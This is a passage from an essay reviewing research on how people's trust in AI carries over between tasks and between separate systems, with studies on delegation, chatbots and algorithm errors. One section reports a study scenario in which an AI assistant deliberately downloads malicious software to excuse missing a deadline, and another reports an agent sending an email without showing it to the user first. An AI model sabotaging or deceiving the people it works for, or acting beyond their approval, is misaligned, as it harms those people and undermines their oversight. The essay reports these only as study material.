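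Results for the hard crop were mixed. With small, steady random effects, people delegated it slightly less when the AI was bad at the easy crop than when it was good at both (73% against 78%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. With rare but large effects, they delegated it more (82% against 71%), which Erlei and colleagues had not expected. Participants in that group also reported more confidence in the AI's predictions for the hard crop. The AI's nearly perfect record on the hard crop may have stood out more because its predictions for the easy crop were always 10 to 14 units off.

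Of the four comparisons, two showed people treating the AI's performance on separate tasks as one thing, one was inconclusive and one went the other way. The authors also point out that the two tasks were very similar. Both involved forecasting water for a crop from the same three measurements, so a participant who saw the AI fail on one crop had some reason to doubt it on the other. That reason is weaker because participants could see the AI's record on each crop, although 30 rounds were too few to show fully how well it forecast.

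### The same writing assistant in two languages

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, looked for the same effect in ordinary writing, which is closer than crop forecasting to how most people use AI. They recruited 32 bilingual people in writing-related jobs to write two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish, with help from an AI writing tool. Half started in English and half in Spanish. The tool's underlying model was better at following instructions and producing persuasive text in English than in Spanish, but it paraphrased equally well in both.

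The writers who started in English asked the tool to draft text 28 times during that task. Those who wrote in English after working in Spanish asked it only 10 times, though the English tool was the same. Their English advertisements also resembled the AI's text less closely. The weaker help they got in Spanish seems to have made them rely on the tool less in English.

The evidence for positive spillover is weaker. Writers used the drafting feature more in Spanish if they had already worked in English, and the difference was statistically significant. But their finished Spanish advertisements were about as close to the AI's text as those of people who had started in Spanish, with a difference of about 1%. They asked for more drafts but apparently didn't use more of the AI's text. Writers used the tool's other features much less, and that use showed no clear pattern.

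Even the stronger result needs caution because the sample is so small. Twenty-eight requests among 16 writers is fewer than two each, so a few enthusiasts could account for much of the gap. The group that started in English used the drafting feature more in both languages. This could be spillover, with a good or bad first impression lasting into the second task, or one group could simply have contained more people who liked using AI. The English and Spanish results come from the same 32 people, so they aren't two independent confirmations.

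The difference in use also had no visible consequences. In a second experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 720 people read either one of the advertisements or the charity's own mission statement, then divided £1.50 they had been given between themselves and the charity. Average donations did not depend on which language the writer had started in. How often the writer asks for help may not matter much for a short advertisement.

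### Judging unfamiliar answers by familiar ones

In all of these experiments, people could find out how well the AI was doing through feedback or by reading its text. The teacher can't judge an inheritance tax plan that way, but she can check an answer about her rent and may use the result to decide how far to believe the assistant's other answers.

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) showed 300 people a series of pictures, each with an AI's statement of what it was, and asked whether the AI was right. Half of the participants saw animals and half saw shapes. Some pictures were familiar, such as a cat or a circle. The others were obscure animals, such as the markhor, or shapes the researchers had invented, such as the "Pyrangle". Nobody received feedback. Participants judged the AI's answers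 almost perfectly on familiar shapes but did no better than guessing on invented ones.

People used the AI's answers about familiar pictures to judge its answers about unfamiliar ones. After the AI named a familiar shape correctly, the odds that they would accept its next answer about an unfamiliar shape were 1.62 times as high as after a mistake. For animals, the figure was 1.56. Someone who would accept half of the AI's answers about unfamiliar pictures after a mistake would accept about 62% of them after a correct answer for shapes, and about 61% for animals. When the researchers asked how they had decided, many participants described judging the AI this way.

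The odds ratio doesn't isolate the effect of a single picture. The AI was 80% accurate in the first ten rounds, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten, so a mistake on a familiar picture usually came when the AI was making many other mistakes. Some of the effect probably reflects a gradual loss of trust over the middle rounds. Either way, people judged the AI's answers on unfamiliar pictures by its answers on pictures they could check.

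This was sensible, because the researchers had set up the AI so that its accuracy rose and fell for the whole series of pictures. But it doesn't seem to have helped much, since participants were right about the AI's unfamiliar answers only about half the time, for both animals and shapes. Pareek and colleagues also note that the rule can create unwarranted trust or distrust when a system's accuracy differs between the two kinds of task.

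The teacher faces this danger because the questions she can check most easily are those with a clear answer on an official page, and an assistant is probably at its best on those questions. Her sample would then be biased in the assistant's favour even if she checked every answer carefully.

After the AI's accuracy dropped in the middle rounds, its return to 80% restored only some of the lost trust. Before the last ten rounds, some groups read a message from the AI. An apology helped, and a denial of responsibility was the least effective message. A message saying that the model had been updated worked best and left trust higher than it had been at the start. The AI's accuracy was the same for everyone, so the update message raised trust without any improvement in performance to justify it. Only 30 people per task read each message, but the pattern was similar for shapes and animals.

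### When people set trust task by task

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent like this one. Each student gave it the same five jobs in the same order: find a tuition fee deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan two days of work, and check that an assignment was ready to submit.

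After each job, the students rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5. The email scored 3.10, while the other four jobs scored between 3.80 and 3.95. The students also rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before it acted, and the email scored 4.65 while no other job scored above 2.85. All 20 complained that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, including one who admitted telling it to send the message once it was written.

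The stakes alone don't explain this. The researchers designed the assignment check to have the most serious consequences, yet students trusted the agent with it about as much as they trusted it to plan their week. They could review its choice of file before acting on it, but they couldn't take back an email to a professor once the agent had sent it.

The sequence of ratings provides some further evidence that the students judged each job separately. Trust was 3.90 for the first job, 3.10 for the email and 3.95 for the internship comparison that followed. If an unpleasant surprise lowers trust in everything a system does, the email should have lowered the third rating too. But no group skipped the email, so we can't tell whether the third rating would have been higher without it.

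The students may also have thought the agent was worse at email. They rated its success on that task at 3.70, compared with at least 4.30 on the others, and lower trust in a function that works less well is good calibration. Because everyone did the tasks in the same order, the researchers could not fully separate the effects of the task from those of practice and novelty. This version of OpenClaw also sent emails without asking, so the students were partly reacting to one design decision. An agent that showed a draft first might have scored much better.

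Even without these problems, the study would not contradict the evidence for carry-over, because average trust can differ between tasks while each person's trust in one task still affects their trust in the next. Suppose everyone trusts an agent less with email than with files, but a good experience with files raises trust in both by 5 points. The averages would look as if people set trust separately for each task, even though some trust had carried over. To detect carry-over, researchers would have to vary how well the agent handled the first job and see whether the ratings for later jobs changed.

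Pochampally and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile their results with the three-task experiment. People may carry over a general sense of how competent a system is, but decide separately for each task how much it can do without asking. Their data fit this idea. The students agreed much more about which jobs they wanted to approve the system's actions in than about which jobs they trusted it with. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (everyone ranks the jobs in the same order), agreement was 0.44 for approval and 0.20 for trust.

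If this is right, people may be better protected against systems that take actions than against systems that answer a wider range of questions. Sending a message or filing a tax return is an obvious step, and it seems to make people stop and think about whether they want the system to take it. Nothing prompts the same thought when the teacher moves from asking about rent to asking about inheritance tax, because the new answer appears in the same place and in the same confident style as the last one.

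## How people infer general ability from particular successes

The retired teacher has seen an AI system answer questions about rent and has to guess how well one would handle inheritance tax. If she were judging a new accountant, she could reasonably assume that one who handles a difficult question well can probably handle an easier one, and that one who gets basic sums wrong is probably not worth paying. People seem to judge AI the same way, but this works only if the questions that are hard for people are also hard for the machine.

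In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use a two-part model to describe how people infer general ability from particular successes. In the first part, each person or machine has a single level of ability in a subject, each task has a single level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Exam designers use similar models to score standardised tests. In the second part, which Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection, people assume that tasks that are difficult for humans are also difficult for AI.

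Suppose a good accountant gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a poor one gets 80% and 20%. A client initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new accountant is good. A right answer raises that 50% to 54% if the question was easy and to 75% if it was hard. A wrong answer lowers it to 20% if the question was easy and to 33% if it was hard. The client therefore learns most from successes on hard questions and failures on easy ones.

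This reasoning is sound for accountants, but it can fail for a machine whose mistakes follow a different pattern. Formal exams have the same problem. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a test written for people is valid for a language model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do.

### Guessing the next answer from the last one

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured the "human generalization function", their term for how people use what they have seen a model get right or wrong to predict its answers to other questions. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after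 pairs, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and medicine to logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers had to train a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and collected more of those. This is evidence that people often keep their judgements separate, and it fits the small causal carry-over between unrelated tasks in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues.

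When people did change their minds, it was more often because of a mistake. A BERT model trained on the survey predicted a change after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones. For example, it predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would do little to change people's expectations about advanced chemistry, but that a wrong answer probably would. The client in the example reacts the same way when an accountant gets an easy question wrong.

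Vafa and colleagues compared these expectations with the actual performance of eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, using BERT's predictions to stand in for people's beliefs. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When mistakes counted so heavily that a person should use a model only if she was 99% sure it would answer correctly, Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 came last with 0.379. The researchers concluded that larger models can create false confidence.

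That conclusion rests on a very small difference. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and roughly equals one minus the average chance people gave it of getting them right. This implies that people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance on the questions it failed, compared with 61% for Alpaca. The score also doesn't reflect how many questions each model failed, and GPT-4 presumably failed far fewer. Under a second scoring method, GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at a 95% threshold and the worst only at 99%.

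In a smaller but more informative test in the same paper, the researchers repeated the survey with school chemistry and simple logic questions, using answers from 15 people as well as from language models. Respondents knew that an answer might come from a person or a model, but not which. Across 585 pairs of questions, they predicted the people's performance better than the models'. The more confident respondents were that a person would get the next question right, the more often that person did. This link was much less clear for the models.

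Respondents did not know whether a person or a model had answered, so they could hardly have used different rules for the two. The same rule probably worked better for people. Someone who can solve one logic puzzle can usually solve a similar one, but the models of the time were less consistent. Llama-2, for example, correctly worked out one player's position after a series of swaps in a football team, then failed an almost identical puzzle about another player. The test included only 15 people and two subjects, so it can't show how general the difference is.

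### Hard sums and easy sums

Dreyfuss and Raux tested human projection more directly, with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. Adults recruited online got 67% right on average, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82%. How hard people found a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it, since ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

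In one study, 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on a set of problems, and 911 others predicted how ChatGPT would do. Both groups expected worse results on problems that people find hard. For every 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, expectations fell by almost 7 points for a person and about 3 points for ChatGPT. People thought ChatGPT would solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest.

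Their average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to the true figure, so projection had not inflated their trust overall. It had made them trust ChatGPT too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones, even though difficulty made no difference to the results.

About 800 people then learned how ChatGPT had done on one problem and revised their prediction for another. The researchers' estimates imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Both results fit the rule, but people always had to predict how ChatGPT would do on a hard problem. Success on another hard problem may therefore have raised expectations partly because the two problems were alike, as Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge. For the same reason,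 the experiment can't show whether success on hard problems makes people expect success on easy ones.

Another of their experiments comes closer to that. Each of 117 participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either an AI system or a random person, and saw after each whether the answer was right. People solved 78% of the half that were easy for them and 23% of the half that were hard. The AI solved 66% of both kinds, so the best policy was to use it only for the hard ones. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind.

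Some participants met the AI as "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and replies that appeared as if someone were typing them, much as ChatGPT and Claude present themselves. Others met a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% of people gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black box group. Fewer people in the Morgan group chose the best policy (55%, compared with 73%). An earlier round with 309 people found the same difference in overuse but no difference in how many chose the best policy, apparently because many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard.

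Using the AI too widely lowered the expected score a little, but much less than not using it at all. Someone who gave the AI all 20 final problems could expect about 13.2 right answers, compared with 14.4 under the best policy and 10.1 with no AI.

### A parenting chatbot's strange mistakes

The field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux used Dewey, a guarded chatbot on the website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of staff-checked answers. If nothing matches closely enough, it suggests other questions or says it has no answer. Its advice is therefore good, but it sometimes answers a different question from the one the parent asked.

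The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents five real conversations with Dewey. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones that differed between two randomly assigned groups. One group saw understandable mistakes, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. The other saw stranger ones, such as a discussion of baby food brands in reply to the same question. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer equally useless.

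Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75% more among those who saw the strange mistakes. At the end, 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who saw the strange mistakes used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the other group. The choice of link is better evidence than later use, because those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people.

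If a human adviser answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food, parents would have good reason to doubt everything else the adviser said. When Dewey does this, the mistake comes from the software that matches questions to answers, so it isn't evidence about the quality of the stored advice. It may be evidence about how often the matching fails, so a larger loss of trust isn't necessarily irrational.

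Because both groups saw the same successes, the experiment shows how people lose trust in a guarded system, but not how they gain trust that might carry over elsewhere. It suggests that a few odd mistakes could lead people to trust a system too little even when it usually works well.

Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projection is a bias. A person who knows little about how an AI system works needs some starting point for judging it, and human performance is a familiar one. Learning about each task separately would eventually be more accurate, but it would take longer.

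### Whether the rule still misleads

Both studies used models that are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated either study with a current one. The closest follow-up is *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment in which people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's. It did not test whether people could predict when an AI's answers would be right.

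A related mistake is to expect that a tool that helps with hard tasks will also save time on easy ones. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people expected AI help to save an average of 68.5 seconds per task and to speed up 18 of the 24 tasks. It saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no detectable difference on easy ones.

Much better evidence exists on how current models handle easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. The paper also used these tries to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants in a group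 correctly four times each.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. On the stricter measure, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

For a person who asks a question once, accuracy on a single try matters more. Suppose someone has heard that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and concludes that it can count coffee mugs. For the best models, that belief is too optimistic by only 2 to 4 percentage points. These models probably do even better on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The same belief would be much too optimistic for small, fast models. The two lowest scorers were right on 75% and 69% of single tries.

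The stricter figure matters for jobs that an AI system has to do many times without a mistake. If its errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models do better because their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer, got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so asking it the same question again would rarely expose a mistake.

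Success on a similar question is not a reliable check either. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake somewhere in a group of four variants, it usually answered the other three correctly every time. (This was true of 61% to 85% of such groups, depending on the model.)

Human difficulty was a misleading guide to which kinds of question the models would fail. People did worst on mathematical and reasoning questions, getting 76% to 77% right, and best on questions about pictures, getting 84% right. The models got 98% of the mathematical questions right but only 83% of those about pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, the models tended to be less accurate where people were more accurate (correlation −0.64). The researchers left out all questions that were easy for both people and models, which may exaggerate this pattern.

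In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, human difficulty still helped predict which puzzles a model would solve. GPT-5.6 Sol, on its highest setting, solved 95.3% of the puzzles that people got right in all three human attempts and 72.5% of those that people missed every time. Perhaps people's sense of difficulty predicts AI performance better within one kind of task than between kinds as different as mathematics and reading a picture.

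The teacher's tax questions involve text, where current models are strongest. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving pictures. But in about 8%, the model solved the familiar version of a problem and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. A model could get a tax question wrong in the same way if the teacher's situation differed from the usual case in one important detail. The models in the test had no search tools or standing instructions, so the products people use may do better or worse.

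### A success that says little about the next request

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI model to a bridge. The pylons are things the model knows, and the planks between them sag more where the gap is longer. If spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the bridge's length is in the long ones. Users therefore meet a model's weak spots more often than its average quality would suggest, and they can't see which things it knows.

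A guarded system like GOV.UK Chat can reverse this by keeping people on the short spans.

The teacher learned from GOV.UK Chat that new landlords must register for self-assessment by 5 October. Few people could give that date from memory, and she would rightly be impressed by a person who did, but GOV.UK Chat had fetched the official page before the model wrote its answer. To plan how to reduce inheritance tax, an assistant would instead have to find out about her house, her family and any gifts she has made, then decide which rules apply and what she should do.

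The teacher learns little about the model's tax planning from a correct registration date, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong model gives a sound inheritance tax plan 90% of the time and a weak one 50%, so before any experience the teacher should expect a sound plan 70% of the time. When given the right page, a strong model gives the correct registration date 98% of the time and a weak one 95%. A correct date therefore raises the chance that the model is strong from 50% to 50.8%, and the chance of a sound plan from 70% to 70.3%.

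Now suppose she judges the model as if it were a person answering from memory, and thinks a strong adviser would know the date 60% of the time and a weak one 10%. The same correct answer would raise her estimate of the chance that the model is strong to 86%, and that its plan is sound to 84%, inflating her trust by about 14 points.

On these numbers, 50 correct answers in a row from the guarded chatbot would be weaker evidence than one correct answer from memory. But if the page helped less, so that weak models misread it one time in five, ten correct answers in a row would be stronger evidence than one from memory.

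## How trust and distrust spread between separate AI systems

The retired teacher sees GOV.UK Chat and a general assistant as separate products with different names and owners. Months of good experience with one will raise her trust in the other only if she sees them as alike in some way. Experiments suggest that people treat automated systems as a group, but nearly all of those experiments begin with a system failing.

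### One bad gauge among good ones

Much of the evidence comes from simulated flying. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people do a tracking task that imitated flying a drone while also watching two gauges for signs of failure. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants could have learned how reliable each aid was, but the results suggested that they did not judge the two separately. In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), Keller and Rice paired an unreliable aid with a perfect one. People again tended to treat the two as a unit, a pattern called system-wide trust, and so trusted the perfect aid less.

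Rice and Geels tested whether people had shown system-wide trust only because they were too busy steering to keep track of two aids. *Using system-wide trust theory to make predictions about dependence* (2010) describes experiments that dropped the steering task, raised the number of aids to four and varied how much information and feedback people got. System-wide trust persisted in almost every version. Geels, Rice and colleagues also used four gauges in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2011), with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

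In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) used eight gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven never made a mistake. For some participants the poor aid raised false alarms, and for others it missed real failures. Both kinds of error made people use the seven perfect aids less, but false alarms had a larger effect. People became less willing to act when a perfect aid raised an alarm and to leave a gauge alone when its aid was silent. False alarms may be easier to notice, since the operator looks at the gauge and finds nothing wrong.

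These results don't show how people judge several aids as a group. People might average the aids' reliability. If one aid is 70% reliable and seven are 100% reliable, the average is about 96%, so they would trust the perfect aids slightly too little and the poor one 26 points too much. Or they might judge the whole group by its worst member, in which case all eight would seem unreliable. The worry about guarded systems depends on people doing something like averaging, so that good aids raise trust in a poor one, but the gauge experiments focused on how a poor aid lowers trust in good ones.

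They also used aids that sat side by side in one simulated aircraft. A pilot could reasonably assume that the same engineers had built all of them, so the aids were more like parts of one product than two apps on a phone. Even within one product, it is not settled whether distrust spreads. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, called it an unresolved question whether someone whose cruise control fails also loses trust in the car's other automated functions.

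### Whether a good aid lifts a poor one

*Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) tested whether trust spreads from a good system to a poor one. In the experiment, 330 people, mostly students, carried out a simulated search of an office building. Each person watched two video feeds at once and decided whether each five-second clip showed a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or an empty room. Each feed had its own decision aid, which recommended an answer that the person could accept or ignore.

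Each aid was right either 75% or 95% of the time, though Ross did not tell participants this. In an earlier test with one feed, people working alone got about 82% right, so the 95% aid was more accurate than they were and the 75% aid was less accurate. Some participants had two 95% aids, some had two 75% aids and some had one of each. After 60 clips on each feed, they rated their trust in each aid from 1 to 9.

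The poor aid scored 5.59 when the other aid was also poor and 6.03 when the other was good. This is weak evidence of positive spillover. Ross got a p-value of 0.04 using a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09, which most researchers would not count as significant. The good aid scored 7.07 when the other aid was also good and 6.84 when the other was poor, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

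The scores also show that people partly merged their judgments of the two aids. Good aids scored about 1.5 points higher than poor ones when each person's two aids were equally reliable. Among people with one good and one poor aid, the gap was 0.8, roughly halfway between the 1.5 expected if they had judged the aids separately and the zero expected if they had treated them as a unit.

Higher trust in the poor aid did not lead people to rely on it more. They agreed with it on about 77% of clips whether its partner was good or poor. They agreed with the good aid slightly less when its partner was poor (83% of clips rather than 85%). The aids' effect on each other was therefore mainly positive for trust ratings but mainly negative for behaviour.

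Agreement is an imprecise measure of reliance, however, because it includes cases where people reached the same answer on their own. A person who ignored the poor aid and was right 82% of the time would still agree with it on more than 60% of clips. A small change in how often people followed the aid could therefore be hard to detect.

Ross also varied where participants believed the aids' recommendations came from. Some thought they came from two students who had done the task before, some from two identical robots, and some from two different robots. The table shows how much an aid's trust rating changed when it was paired with an aid of the other quality.

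| Supposed teammates | Poor aid, with a good partner | Good aid, with a poor partner |
|---|---|---|
| Two students | +0.90 | +0.56 |
| Two different robots | +0.44 | −0.70 |
| Two identical robots | +0.04 | −0.58 |

Of these six changes, only the rise in trust in the poor student and the fall in trust in the good robot paired with a different poor robot were statistically significant. When the aids were presented as people, trust in both the good and the poor one rose. When they were presented as robots, a good partner raised trust in the poor aid by about 0.2 points on average, while a poor partner lowered trust in the good one by about 0.6.

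Distrust appeared to spread more than trust in the robot results, but each group had only about 33 people, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size between the two effects. Identical robots also showed almost no positive spillover, which is odd because people had more reason to expect them to perform alike. Ross had predicted the most spillover for identical robots and the least for people, but the trust ratings showed the opposite.

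Participants in Ross's experiment used both aids at the same time, for about ten minutes, and could compare them clip by clip. The teacher used one system for months and then opened another. Without a side-by-side comparison, she might carry over more trust than the participants did, or she might judge the new product afresh.

### Judging other AI systems by one failure

More recent studies test whether people treat AI as a single group, so that news about one system changes what they expect from the rest. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports the largest set, 13 experiments with 3,724 people in total. In the first, participants read an article, based on a real case, about a disabled woman in Arkansas. The state had mistakenly cut her care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and half that a person had.

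Participants then rated how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would miscalculate benefits in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Longoni and colleagues found gaps of about half a point in a nationally representative American sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. They use the term algorithmic transference for people's tendency to generalise an algorithm's failure more widely than a person's.

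These gaps may not be spillover. The basic design had no group that read about no failure, so we can't tell how much the article changed anyone's expectations. Participants may already have thought that government algorithms make more mistakes than government staff. In some of the later experiments, Longoni and colleagues told everyone that between 35% and 40% of benefit calculations are wrong, which should have narrowed any difference in starting expectations. But that figure did not distinguish between algorithms and people, so participants could still have assumed that algorithms were worse.

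In another experiment in the series, some participants read that states hire different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. These participants rated the second algorithm's chance of error at 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those who did not read this. The rating for a second person hardly changed. If people simply disliked algorithms in general, reading about contractors should not have lowered the algorithm's rating much, so at least part of the effect is probably spillover.

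People also thought errors less likely when they knew about a safeguard. In a further experiment, the second state's algorithm made only a first calculation and a person made the final decision. Participants rated its chance of error at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm working alone.

The failures also seemed to discourage people from using public services. Parents who had read about an algorithm's mistakes and were told to suppose their own state used one said they were less likely to apply for family benefits than parents who had read about a person's mistakes and would be dealing with a person. That comparison has the same weakness as the others, because some parents would prefer a human official whatever they had read.

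Two later projects had similar results. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* and again found that people generalise errors by AI more broadly than comparable errors by people. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) used several different tasks to test whether seeing one algorithm perform badly makes people less willing to use unrelated algorithms, and Biswas and colleagues report that it does. The suggested reason is that a bad experience lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together, which then affects their willingness to use the next algorithm.

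### When an AI system behaves badly on purpose

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included the comparison group that most of the benefit experiments lacked. Participants read about an assistant in an office with a deadline. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others like it were to do various immoral things, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

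In the first experiment, with about 720 people, the assistant was either a chatbot or a human personal assistant. The bad behaviour raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93, and for human assistants in general from 2.67 to 3.49. Both increases were clear, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. People generalised from one human assistant to others almost as readily as from one chatbot to others.

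The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked how likely AIs or humans in general were to behave immorally. The rating for AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61, while the rating for humans rose only from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, although even after Ezal's sabotage, participants rated AIs as less likely than humans to behave immorally.

This is good evidence that one AI system can affect people's opinions of all the others, but it concerns trust in their morals, not their performance. The scenario was also so strange that many people misread it. The analysis left out about 18% of the people recruited for the two experiments, mostly because they failed checks on what they had read, such as whether the assistant was a person or an AI.

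### Why people might lump AI systems together

Longoni and colleagues think the cause is that people see AI systems as more alike than they see humans. Psychologists have long known that we see more variety within our own group than in others, and AI is far outside our own group. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.46 for people doing the same work. Those who saw more similarity also expected more errors from the second system, and this accounted statistically for most of the gap between algorithms and people.

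That statistical result is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants rated the similarity after predicting the errors. Someone who has just predicted that the next algorithm will probably fail too may rate algorithms as similar to be consistent. The experiment about contractors is stronger evidence, because the researchers varied how similar the algorithms seemed.

A simpler explanation, which Manoli and colleagues touch on, is that people have met thousands of other people but only a few AI systems. In the Beta-Binomial model, someone whose view of a group rests on the equivalent of four observations, half of them good, would lower her estimate from 50% to 40% after one bad case. With 400 observations, again half of them good, the same case would lower it by about a tenth of a percentage point. One act of sabotage by an AI system may therefore lower someone's trust in AI much more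 than the same act by a person would lower their trust in people.

If spillover happens because people have little experience with AI, it should shrink as they use more systems and see how they differ, but it should last if the cause is that AI will always seem foreign. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Participants who scored well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised as much as those who scored badly, and so did the technology workers, but knowing facts about algorithms is different from having used many of them.

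Another reason, according to Dai and colleagues, is that people think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. That would explain why an error seems permanent, but it explains less well why people would hold one system's error against another, unless they also think the two share the same flaw.

Which of these explanations is right matters for the worry about guarded systems. If people think AI systems are alike, trust after a success should spread as readily as distrust after a failure, since either result would be evidence about the other systems. If they think AI is inflexible, distrust should spread further, because a success would show only that a system can do the job it was built for, while a failure would suggest a limitation that other systems might share.

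### One failure against many successes

None of these experiments on AI as a group included a success. Richardson and colleagues studied poor performance, Longoni and colleagues and Dai and colleagues studied errors, and Manoli and colleagues compared bad behaviour with neutral behaviour. No published experiment appears to have given people good experience with one chatbot and then measured their trust in a separate, less constrained one. The closest to a direct test is still Ross's office search, in which trust rose slightly and reliance did not visibly change.

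Researchers could easily fill part of the gap by repeating the Arkansas experiment with two more groups and comparing positive with negative spillover. One new group would read about an algorithm that calculated everyone's care correctly, and the other would read nothing about an algorithm's record. The difference between these two groups would be positive spillover, and the difference between the group that reads nothing and the group that reads about the failure would be negative spillover.

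I'd expect a single failure to have the larger effect, and so would an ideal learner in many ordinary situations.

Someone might think that AI systems as a group are either good (right 95% of the time) or mediocre (right 75% of the time), and that the two are equally likely. She would then expect the next system she meets to be right 85% of the time. One right answer from any AI system would raise that figure to about 86%, but one wrong answer would lower it to about 78%. The wrong answer changes her estimate nearly six times as much because she expected a right one, so it gives her more information.

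By the same arithmetic, good experience can inflate trust even when people react strongly to failure. Seven right answers are enough to cancel one wrong one, so a guarded chatbot that gives 49 good answers and one bad one would raise her estimate for AI in general to almost 95%, close to the highest she thinks possible. Safeguards make failures rare, so people who use a well-guarded system have many small increases in trust and very few large decreases.

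Real people may not add up evidence like this. They may stop noticing successes once a system works as expected, but remember a failure for years. They also hear about failures that affect other people, since the news reports on a benefits algorithm that wrongly cuts someone's care but not on one that calculates correctly every week. For someone who reads a lot about AI but uses only GOV.UK Chat, bad news about other systems could outweigh her own good experience.

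Research on trust between people gives some reason to expect both trust and distrust to spread between AI systems. As Manoli and colleagues note, people hold a criminal's relatives partly responsible for the crime, and a friendly encounter with one member of an unfamiliar group often improves opinions of the whole group. Studies of contact between ethnic and national groups have often found that a bad encounter changes attitudes more than a good one, but that people have many more good encounters. If AI is similar, the overall effect depends on how many good and bad encounters a person has.

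The comparison with people is limited. Someone who has a pleasant conversation with a foreigner may become less anxious about meeting other foreigners, and that is probably much of why her opinion of them improves. The teacher instead needs to know whether an assistant can plan for inheritance tax. Feeling more comfortable with AI would make her readier to ask, but it wouldn't help her judge the answer.

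### Trust in AI across whole populations

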